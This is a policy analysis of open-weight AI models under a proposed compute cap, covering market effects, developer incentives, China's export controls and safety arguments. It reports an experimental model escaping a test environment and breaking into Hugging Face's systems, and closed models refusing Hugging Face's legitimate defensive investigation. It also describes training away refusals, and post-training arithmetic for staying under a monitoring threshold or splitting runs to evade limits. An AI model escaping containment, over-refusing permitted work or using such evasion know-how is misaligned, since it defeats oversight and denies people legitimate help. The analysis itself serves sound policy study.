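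If Taboga's reading is right, an open release may hurt other challengers more than incumbents. Newcomers that build applications can use the free model, but those that hoped to sell their own models have to compete with it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index until K3 appeared.

### The access restrictions of June 2026

In early June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from using its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening users was so complicated that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Soon afterward, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6.

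Companies that had built products on these models had no say in this. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music startup, told Dawn that losing Fable had been a powerful moment for seeing open source as an alternative. Oren Michels, the head of Barndoor AI, said that depending on one frontier model makes a product much less reliable, and that companies no longer buy from a single developer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 at around the same time. It nearly matched the best closed models on several benchmarks, and copies that users had downloaded could not be withdrawn.

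The restrictions appear to have sped up a shift to open models that was already happening. Open models had been gaining share on Vercel's gateway since April, and they kept gaining after Fable 5 returned on July 1. Their share rose from 28 percent on June 24 to a record 62 percent on August 22, according to Constellation Research. The suspension can explain little of the increase after Fable 5's return.

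Fable 5's daily volume on the gateway quickly returned almost exactly to its old level, and the model soon accounted for 13 percent of all spending. But nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Some earlier users may have found a substitute and kept it, although the data do not show where they went.

Open weights therefore gave customers a fallback when a model was withdrawn, though not a full replacement. That fallback also depends on governments continuing to tolerate the open models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies AI, told Dawn that China, too, might not want models as powerful as Mythos to be open.

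### Discipline, displacement and the effect of a cap

Open releases have displaced incumbents from some cheap, high-volume work, as Google's losses on Vercel's gateway show. There is also some evidence that they put competitive pressure on incumbents, who have cut certain prices and whose customers can threaten to leave. But at the expensive end of the market, Anthropic's premium grew as open models improved. The second premise holds for products that need a cheap and competent model, but not yet for the difficult work that brings in most of the money.

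A cap could change this, because incumbents depend on a steady supply of better models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old. Open models take about six months to catch up, so they had probably not yet matched the products that earned most of that revenue. The figure overstates how much customers value having a model ahead of the open ones, because some customers move to each new version regardless. Still, an incumbent would find it harder to keep charging a premium if it could no longer release a clearly better model every few months.

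Incumbents' ability to charge a premium for their models would depend on how strict the cap is. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP and continued research, open models could plausibly match a frozen frontier within a year or so, and competition among hosts would then push prices toward the cost of running the model. Incumbents could charge extra only for what surrounds the model, such as software, support and a place in products people already use. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP with tight limits on research, open models might never catch up, and incumbents might keep their premium.

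A cap might also slow the growth in total use that has protected incumbents so far. The four companies' traffic on OpenRouter nearly tripled even as their share fell to 23 percent. If total use had stayed at its January 2026 level, that fall in share would have cut their traffic by about 63 percent. Use could keep growing for years under a cap as more businesses adopt existing models, but fewer new abilities would probably lead to fewer new uses. Incumbents that lost share would then be more likely to lose revenue.

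A compute cap would make this insurance more valuable, because the authority enforcing the cap might also withdraw a closed model, and newcomers might have no lawful way to train a replacement.

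## Who releases strong models, and whether a cap would change their reasons

Newcomers can fall back on open-weight models only if someone keeps paying to train strong ones and releasing them for free. The companies that have done this had commercial or political reasons, and a cap would weaken some of those reasons more than others.

### What developers gain from a free model

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it could give models away without hurting its main business. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business model and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. Llama 3.1 was free and almost equaled GPT-4o, which also made it harder for OpenAI to charge a high price. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls such releases "strategic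 market openness". In his account, a large developer in effect outsources part of its work to the firms that adapt its model, and may gain some control over them. He expects competition for technological leadership to keep producing open releases.

Nvidia benefits when more people run models, whoever trained them. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) points out that wider use of open models can raise demand for Nvidia's chips, systems and software. In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, whose members, including Mistral, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab, pool research, data and computing resources to build open frontier models.

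Releasing Qwen models can bring customers to Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba charges companies to host and run Qwen models that they could also download, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. They cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, and anyone who has built on Qwen is a potential customer for the hosting service.

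DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have used open releases to win users who had no reason to trust an unfamiliar supplier. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says openness brought Chinese developers worldwide adoption and brand recognition but lost them some revenue. Moonshot recovers part of that revenue through K3's licence, which requires large hosts to reach an agreement with it.

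Other suppliers have different businesses to support. Xiaomi, which released its open MiMo-V2.6 models in September 2026, sells phones, cars and appliances that could use them. Mistral, a French company, can offer customers open models developed outside the United States and China.

China's government also has an interest in open releases. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes openness as a way to compensate, because developers around the world help improve open models. Open weights may also make Chinese chips easier to adopt in place of Nvidia's. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, as Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*.

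That same month, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* judged that Chinese developers supplied nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models. The third premise therefore depends heavily on Chinese policy.

### Meta and Alibaba close some of their models

Meta made Llama's weights widely available through 2025. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and an interface for developers, without downloadable weights. In August, as the Hindustan Times reported, it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. Meta now offers both open-weight and closed models, as OpenAI already did by keeping its flagship models closed and releasing gpt-oss under the Apache licence.

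The reason Zuckerberg gave in 2024 does not apply to Muse Spark, because once Meta offers other developers access to a model, free copies of it compete with Meta's own service.

Alibaba also kept the weights closed when it launched Qwen4-Max on November 16, 2026. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and costs $1.50 per million input tokens. According to Transpacifica, Alibaba had already kept its best model closed by April, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents the November launch as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish the weights of their best models, which suggested that Alibaba was following its own strategy and not a government order.

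Security concerns may have influenced Alibaba's decision in November. The company added stronger safeguards to Qwen4-Max after a series of incidents had raised concern about open-weight models and hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. It promised smaller open versions soon and claimed that the full model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests. A model that good is worth more as a paid service, so the commercial explanation fits both of Alibaba's decisions, while the incidents can explain only the one in November.

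### A two-period model of openness

Xu and colleagues give a formal account of how a developer might choose between opening and closing its model. In their account, an incumbent developer supplies a model, a deployer builds a product on it for end users, and an entrant later offers a competing model.

In the first period the incumbent sets a licence fee and a level of openness, which can range from documentation to downloadable weights. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model to its product. Greater openness makes adaptation easier, so the deployer does more of it, the product improves, people use it more and the incumbent earns more in fees. The deployer also learns how to work with the incumbent's model, which will make that family of models easier to adapt later.

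In the second period the entrant arrives, and the deployer can stay with the incumbent or switch. Openness encourages the deployer to use the incumbent's model, and the experience it gains is a reason to stay. But openness also makes switching easier, because the deployer can reuse some of what the incumbent published, such as configurations and adaptation tools, with the entrant's model.

The incumbent's best choice depends on how much the deployer learns from using its model:

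| Strategy | Learning from use | Fee | Openness | Deployer in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Weak | High | Full | Switches to the entrant |
| Defend | Stronger | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Dominate | Strongest | Low | Greater than in Defend, but partial | Stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost the incumbent too much, so the incumbent opens its model fully and earns what it can before the deployer leaves. When learning is strong enough to make keeping the deployer worthwhile, the incumbent closes its model. When learning is very strong, the incumbent can open its model again, because a low fee encourages so much use that the resulting experience keeps the deployer from leaving.

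Some customers seem to learn little that applies to only one product. Many teams on Vercel's gateway, for example, readily move work between models. Companies that have built their testing and compliance systems around one product probably learn much more that they cannot use elsewhere.

A legal duty to open fully can backfire in this model. An incumbent that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep its customer, so it switches to Harvest and raises its fee. The deployer may then adapt the AI model less, even though it is more open. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss outweighs the later benefit of an easier switch. The trap can disappear if deployers can apply their experience to a rival's model.

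The paper has two limits as a guide to open weights under a cap. It holds the quality of the underlying models fixed, so it doesn't account for an incumbent's technical lead growing or shrinking. It also assumes that the incumbent collects its fee even when fully open. That assumption fits Alibaba's cloud or K3's licence reasonably well, but anyone can host DeepSeek-R1 without paying DeepSeek.

The second limit matters more under a cap. In the model, the incumbent restricts openness only because a rival is coming. If a strict cap kept new rivals out, the incumbent could publish its tools and documentation without fear. Publishing the weights would still create competitors, because every host could then sell the same model.

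### What release costs a leader under a cap

A simple calculation shows how a cap raises the price of creating those competitors. If release would wipe out the profit a developer makes from its lead, then:

cost of release = monthly profit from the model × months the lead would otherwise last

Suppose, for illustration, that a model earns $100 million a month above its running costs. If rivals would match it in four months anyway, releasing it costs the developer $400 million. If a fixed cap would preserve the lead for five years, releasing it costs $6 billion, or 15 times as much. The table adds two intermediate cases, based on the earlier estimates of how long rivals would need to catch up.

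| Illustrative case | Lead lasts | Cost of release |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, rivals match the model quickly | 4 months | $0.4 billion |
| Cap of 10^25 FLOP, research continues | About 12 months | $1.2 billion |
| Cap of 10^24 FLOP, a model like GPT-5, efficiency triples each year | About 46 months | $4.6 billion |
| Fixed cap, no rival can catch up | 60 months | $6.0 billion |

A developer would release the model only if the benefits exceeded this cost. If extra cloud sales and goodwill were worth $500 million, release would be profitable only in the first case.

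The calculation overstates the cost for two reasons. Money earned in five years is worth less than money today, and discounting at 10 percent a year reduces the $6 billion to a little under $5 billion. The developer would also keep some customers after release, because many pay for support, speed or a familiar product. These corrections are too small to change the comparison between four months and five years.

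A cap would also make it harder for developers to release a model without losing sales. They can usually publish this year's model once next year's is ready to sell, but under a fixed cap the next model may be hardly better, so they would be giving away their main product. A company that expected a cap would have reason to withhold weights it might otherwise have published, even before the cap took effect.

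### Why a follower might still release

Followers have less to lose by releasing their models. Suppose a second developer's model is weaker than the leader's and earns $5 million a month above cost, because customers who want the best model buy from the leader. Releasing the weaker model costs the follower at most $300 million over the same five years, and less if another free model is likely to undercut it. In return, the follower can gain users and hosting income while reducing the leader's profits.

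Newcomers need only one of the developers following the leaders to release the weights of a strong model. If three developers had equally good models and one published its weights, the others could no longer charge much for theirs and would have little reason to keep them closed.

But if a follower's model matched the best available and a cap kept others from catching up, the follower could share a profitable market with the incumbents for years, and it would give up that income by releasing the model. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed when it considered the model equal to the best American ones. Developers don't always withhold strong models, since Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same month. Still, the first premise requires a follower to match the incumbents, and a follower that does so has a motive to stop releasing its models. If it stopped, the third premise would fail.

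A developer also gains less from releasing a model if it has no better one to sell later. DeepSeek and Moonshot built their reputations through a series of models, each of which made people curious about the next. Under a fixed cap, the first developer to release a strong model would get most of the attention, and later models of similar strength would get little.

Suppliers whose main business isn't selling models have more durable reasons to release them. Under a cap, Nvidia would lose sales of chips for the largest training runs and would depend more on inference, which free models encourage. A company like Xiaomi would want cheap models for its devices whether or not the strongest models kept improving. The effect on China's national motive is harder to predict. A cap would hold American developers to the same training compute as Chinese ones, which would remove part of the Chinese disadvantage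 that open release helps to offset. American companies would still have more chips for experiments and inference.

A developer willing to release a model also needs a strong one. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, that would have to be a model trained before the cap, and the best of those would belong to the leading developers, who have the most to lose by releasing them.

### China's draft export controls

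Even a developer that wants to publish may need permission. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. On October 16 the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to China's list of export prohibitions and restrictions.

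The most important entry for open weights covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code, architecture designs and methods for faster training or inference. Exporters of this technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, and ChinaTalk both confirm that meeting one test is enough. The table gives the position in October 2026 and what each test would probably catch if a compute cap of 10^25 FLOP were also in force.

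| Test | Chinese models that met it | New models under a cap of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute | None released; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 | None |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Some, because a large model can use few of its parameters at a time |
| Global top ten | Uncertain, because the draft names no ranking | The strongest, at any level of capability |

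The ranking test is the broadest. According to ChinaTalk, a model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialized ability, safety, training efficiency or the volume of requests it handles worldwide. Some models will always rank in the top ten, so the best Chinese models would still be subject to this test even if a cap stopped the frontier from advancing.

China's draft export rules would treat open release leniently. According to the commerce ministry, developers who open-source restricted AI technology would get automatic licences and in most cases could export as soon as they reported it (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. ChinaTalk thinks this gives developers an incentive to publish strong models before the rules become final.

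It is unclear how automatic these licences would be. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. For goods, approval usually takes ten working days. He expects open releases to continue, with the government more interested in monitoring them than in stopping them, but notes that the ministries could later use the same system to delay or block a release.

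The draft would also give developers a small incentive to keep their models closed. A Chinese company would need a licence to publish a restricted model's weights, but not to sell foreigners access to the model through an app or a paid interface. This difference hardly matters if approval is quick, but if approval becomes slow or uncertain, it adds to the commercial reasons for keeping weights private.

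Automatic licences would not cover technologies on the prohibited list, which include models trained on what China classifies as its "core data" and certain tools for generating malicious code, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Developers have already begun to weaken their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A newcomer may therefore receive an open model that its developer has deliberately made worse at some kinds of security work.

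The consultation closed on November 15. On December 1, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) described the final scope as still undecided. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated the changes as proposals.

One part of the announcement is already in force. Since October 16, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. Registration is not a licence, and it is unclear how the requirement applies to open release. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing.

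Open releases have continued under this interim rule. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running AI models more efficiently. Colville thinks the final rules could require a licence for such a release, because DeepInfer speeds up inference for a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro later still. But the supply of Chinese weights now depends partly on officials' continued approval.

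### Publicly funded release

Releasing a model would increasingly threaten a developer's lead, but this would not deter a public body, which has no lead to protect. Aguirre favors public and nonprofit developers for other reasons. Publicly supported research also has a long history, and Foster notes that it produced many well-known AI tools.

Swiss public institutions have already trained a fairly large model. In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus with its weights, code and data documentation. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than DeepSeek-R1 used, but Apertus was not a reasoning model and did not come close to R1's performance. Public money can evidently pay for the training run, but matching the best commercial developers also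 takes experiments and skilled post-training, which cost more and are harder to organize.

Without a cap, a public developer has to fund a larger model every year to stay near the frontier. A fixed cap would make this easier, because the largest permitted run would stay the same size and a good model could serve newcomers for years.

Governments could instead subsidize the companies that use AI. In an economic model by Xu and colleagues, a small subsidy for each use sometimes benefits everyone in the market. In other cases, it leads an incumbent that had been charging a low fee to raise it by more than the subsidy and become less open. The companies using AI then pay more than before, and welfare falls even before counting what the government spent. Paying for an AI model and publishing it avoids this problem because no single company sets the price.

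A government could also buy the right to publish an incumbent's pre-cap model. The incumbent would presumably ask for at least the profit it expected to lose, which was $6 billion in the illustrative case. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, it would usually be cheaper to train a new model and wait for better methods to close the gap. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP with tight limits on research, new models might never be good enough, in which case the government would have to pay the incumbent's price or compel it to publish.

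## Why cap regimes restrict open release, and the replies

A developer with good commercial reasons to publish a model still needs a legal regime that allows it. Miotti's treaty would require information security even for some permitted models, which is hard to reconcile with publishing their weights. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models from safety rules. As written, the MIRI draft is the most permissive of the three.

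### What the MIRI draft allows

Articles IV to VIII of the draft cover training, chips and research, and none forbids a developer from publishing the weights of a lawfully trained model. Either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse a training run above 10^22 FLOP or demand changes to it. The technical body can also ask for copies of the model during and after training, and can order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. The draft does not list open release as a reason for refusal, but inspectors who opposed open release could refuse a run by a developer that planned to publish the weights.

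The draft is stricter about methods than about weights. It bars signatories from publishing banned research, which could include DeepSeek's technical reports that helped other developers keep up. Weights are a less clear case, because anyone who downloads a model can also study its design.

A regime based on the draft could still ban new releases later, because the technical body's tasks include maintaining limits on deployment. The arguments for such a ban concern what happens after people download a model.

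### Release cannot be undone

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, notes that nobody can recall every copy of a released model or ensure that every copy receives safety updates. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI, points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are out. Waiting therefore keeps both options available while the danger is uncertain.

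Licence terms do little to restore control. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. A ban in one country would also do little, because copies cross borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that all countries share.

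Permanence also makes a released model more valuable to a newcomer, as the access restrictions of June 2026 showed. A permanent release does harm only if the model is dangerous, and tests may reveal that beforehand.

Governments could still limit how widely people use a dangerous model after its release. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that running an open-weight model at scale takes specialized chips, usually in central facilities, where governments can intervene. Under the MIRI draft, a government would know where the larger clusters are and could order their owners to stop serving the model. It would struggle more to find someone running Kimi K3 on 16 H200s in an office. Cutting off mass access would help against widespread fraud or hacking, but less against a small group that needed only a few answers about biology.

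A mistaken release could do more harm under a fixed cap, because a dangerous open model might stay as good as anything defenders have. Without a cap, it loses some of its advantage as defenders get better models. But incumbents might have sold a comparable model for years before anyone released an open one, which would give regulators far more evidence about how people misuse such models.

### Safeguards can be trained away

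Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed that the attacker had technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch. With some extra training, the researchers cut the refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving the model's performance on general tests.

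Attempts to make refusals permanent have mostly failed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training can consistently undo existing protections within a few hundred small updates to the weights. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss this. A newcomer that adapts an open model for its customers may therefore have to repeat the original developer's safety work.

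Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to have a more lasting effect. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and at AISI, filtered out documents related to hazardous biology and then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter removed 8.4 percent of the pre-training documents, and the full filtering process used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

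The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the hazardous topics. They resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to add the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

These models were small and weak by current standards, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless topics that stood in for dangerous ones. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and no combination of defenses withstood every attack. OpenAI had less success with a milder measure, roughly halving the amount of data from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Half the data may still be enough for a model to learn from.

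Filtering training data could make a release less dangerous without making it much less useful to newcomers. A firm that sells an office assistant seldom needs a model that knows about dangerous pathogens. Hacking is harder to separate from commercial work, because finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data.

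A compute limit would not prevent tampering. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one eight-hundredth of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. Getting good data may be a bigger obstacle than compute. The relatively harmless dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

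### Nobody can monitor private use

Anyone who runs a private copy of a model escapes the monitoring that a closed model's host can do. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, open-weight developers usually cannot trace a harmful use back to its source. They also cannot make users label AI-generated text and images, because anyone with the weights can remove the labels.

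Monitoring catches some misuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that AI companies have found attempted cyber and biological misuse in their own usage data. Some attackers therefore choose closed models even though the host can watch them. A fair comparison would be between private use of an open model and imperfectly supervised use of a closed one.

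The size of the largest open models also gives some protection against misuse. According to the framework, misuse of these models will probably come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying them takes many chips and considerable skill. Most other users reach them through hosting companies, which can screen requests just as closed developers do. Smaller models have less of this protection because many more people can run them at home.

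The MIRI draft would do little to improve monitoring of incumbents' customers. Its inspectors would check that data centers were not training forbidden models, which they could do without reading anyone's requests. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to detect the training of a new model than to check that an existing one is not being used for dangerous work. They note that AI companies already watch for attempts to make biological weapons, though they are unsure how thoroughly the companies do so.

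### Post-training can raise a model's abilities

A cap limits how capable a model can be when its developer finishes training it. After an open release, anyone can continue the training. Experts can make the model much more capable this way, as DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed.

AI agents may soon supply some of that expertise. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents small base models, which had only been pre-trained, and asked them to improve each one on a particular benchmark. An agent had ten hours on one H100 and access to the web, but no starter code or training data. Across four models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent. The developers' own post-trained versions of the models averaged 51.1 percent.

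Part of this improvement was superficial. Base models often fail because they do not answer in the required format, and a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1 percent. But agents have improved quickly since then. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, reports 34.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 41.8 percent for Fable 5 in his newsletter *Import AI 468*. With Locus, research software from the startup Intology, Opus 5 reached 44.7 percent.

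Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol at this work in Moonshot's own tests but did worse than it in *TrainExplorer* (2026). With Qwen3-4B as the base model, K3 averaged 30.3 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5 percent. Alibaba's own post-trained version of the model averaged 44.8 percent.

Average scores may matter less for misuse than results on a single task, because an attacker might need only one dangerous skill. In Rank and colleagues' tests, an agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89 percent on a test of issuing correct commands to other software. Google's own version scored 67 percent, but Google had to build a general assistant, while the agent could focus on one test.

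OpenAI had much less success when it tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 hacking exercises. Its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and it solved none of five simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which OpenAI's earlier training had addressed. Extra training seems to help most with skills the developer has neglected. It helps less when a model's general ability is the limit, although a skilled developer like Z.ai can sometimes raise that too.

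The MIRI draft would let people do a fair amount of post-training without telling anyone. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. At 40 percent utilization, the time for 16 of them to reach the monitoring threshold is:

10^22 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.56 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days

Scher and colleagues estimate about a week because they assume 50 percent utilization and lower-precision arithmetic, which is twice as fast. The table uses the slower rate.

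| Training or limit | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' longest tampering test | 1.2 × 10^19 | About half an hour |
| One attempt at PostTrainBench | 1.4 × 10^19 | About 40 minutes |
| Intology's larger experiment | 5.8 × 10^21 | 10 days |
| **Monitoring threshold** | 10^22 | 18 days |
| **Limit for post-training** | 10^23 | 6 months |
| $1 million of rented H100s, at $3 an hour | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2.4 years |

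Intology's larger experiment used a little over 4,000 H100-hours, so the whole experiment would fall below the monitoring threshold. Clark reports that Locus scored 51.6 percent and that its models together beat Alibaba's official version of Qwen3-1.7B, though that comparison favors Locus if it trained a separate model for each test.

The attacker that OpenAI imagined would have a harder time. With $1 million of rented chips, the training would use almost five times the compute that the draft allows for post-training, though the figure could be lower because reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently. The strongest open models are also much harder to modify than the small ones in these experiments. An unmonitored cluster would not have enough memory to update all of K3's parameters, so it could use only lighter methods.

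People might try to get around the limits by dividing the work. Kryś and colleagues expect post-training to suit scattered computers well, because many of its techniques need little communication between chips. The draft forbids owners to network small clusters to evade monitoring, and it restricts research on decentralized training. But with open weights, one group could improve a model and publish it, and another could then improve it further. A limit on each run would stop this only if regulators added up the compute used in all the steps, as they would under Aguirre's rules.

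Supporters of open release can reply that chip monitoring already prevents the largest modifications, no matter who holds the weights. A ban on release would therefore add protection mainly against small modifications, such as removing safeguards or training a model in one narrow skill.

### Marginal risk

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a broad consensus had formed by January 2025 that regulators should judge openness by its marginal risk compared with closed models and other existing technology.

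OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could raise the larger model to the company's "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means the model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

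OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the specially trained versions did not reach the High level. In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the updated DeepSeek-R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly improve open models' biological abilities but would not significantly advance them.

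The comparison probably exaggerates the extra risk from gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same hostile training. But its researchers used fairly simple tools and limited data, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI also had an interest in the result. The startup Thinking Machines later reached a similar conclusion about its open model Inkling. According to Clark, versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before its release.

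These results provide little evidence about stronger models. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025 and are now only months behind closed models in hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of releases that each add very little might together bring open models to a dangerous level. A fixed cap would slow this process, because developers could no longer improve new models by using more compute than the cap allows.

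An open release does most to counter entrenchment when it gives newcomers abilities that no other open model has, but such a release may also carry the highest marginal risk. With Kimi K2.6 freely available, another model like it adds little danger and little competition. Publishing an incumbent's best pre-cap model would probably add much more of both. To help newcomers without a matching rise in danger, developers would have to separate the valuable abilities from the harmful ones, which is the aim of data filtering.

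### Safe enough to sell but not to release

A cap regime might forbid open release but let incumbents keep selling their models. If models under the cap are safe, the ban seems only to protect the sellers. If they are dangerous, it is hard to see why incumbents are allowed to run them, especially when some of the incumbents' pre-cap models used ten times the permitted compute.

The suspicion of commercial motives has some basis. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, which put pressure on the two companies' prices. OpenAI had publicly signed a letter supporting open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies ever calling for a ban and wants mandatory tests for all powerful models, open or closed. Many companies on the other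 side have a commercial interest too, because they profit from open models, so neither side's interests settle whether its arguments are right.

One way out of the dilemma is to say that a cap exists to prevent superintelligence, while misuse is a separate problem. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold below the level at which they expect AI built with 2025 methods to be dangerous. A model could be safe in their sense and still help a criminal. This removes the contradiction, but the cap then provides no reason to ban release, so supporters of a ban would have to defend it on the grounds of misuse. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds no substantial evidence that open release makes a loss of control over AI more likely, although its co-author Z.ai publishes open models.

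Open models could still contribute to superintelligence if people used them for AI research outside monitored facilities. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable of helping much. That is less certain now, because the best PostTrainBench score for a single model without special software has risen from 9.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 41.8 percent for Fable 5. But incumbents could use their stronger models for the same research, so this risk is also a reason to supervise incumbents closely.

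Another argument for restricting open release is that compute is only a rough proxy for danger, so some models under the cap may be unsafe to release. Regulators rely on compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, but by the time a developer wants to release the model, testers can examine it directly. The proxy's weakness is therefore a reason to test each model, but it does not justify forbidding every release.

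Testing has its own weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes methods for measuring the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI as still at an early stage. Regulators could respond by requiring a wider margin of safety for open models. But the models incumbents trained before the cap are just as hard to test, and their earlier training date does not make them safe.

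A better answer is that a model may be acceptably safe when a company screens requests and can cut off a customer, but unsafe when anyone can run a modified copy in private. OpenAI was able to remove gpt-oss's refusals, which shows how much a model's safety can depend on who controls its weights. It is therefore consistent to let a company sell access to a model while forbidding it to publish the weights.

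This answer depends on how well incumbents supervise their models. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the break-in. The need for supervision also doesn't justify giving incumbents exclusive use of a model, because a newcomer could run the same weights in a monitored data center, with the same duties to screen requests and block abusers.

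### Defenders' access

Open weights also help people who protect computer systems, because they can adapt a model and run it on their own network. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, closed models blocked its work, presumably because the requests resembled an attack, so the company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems instead. Closed developers could offer trusted defenders special access, but a defender may not have time to apply for it during an attack.

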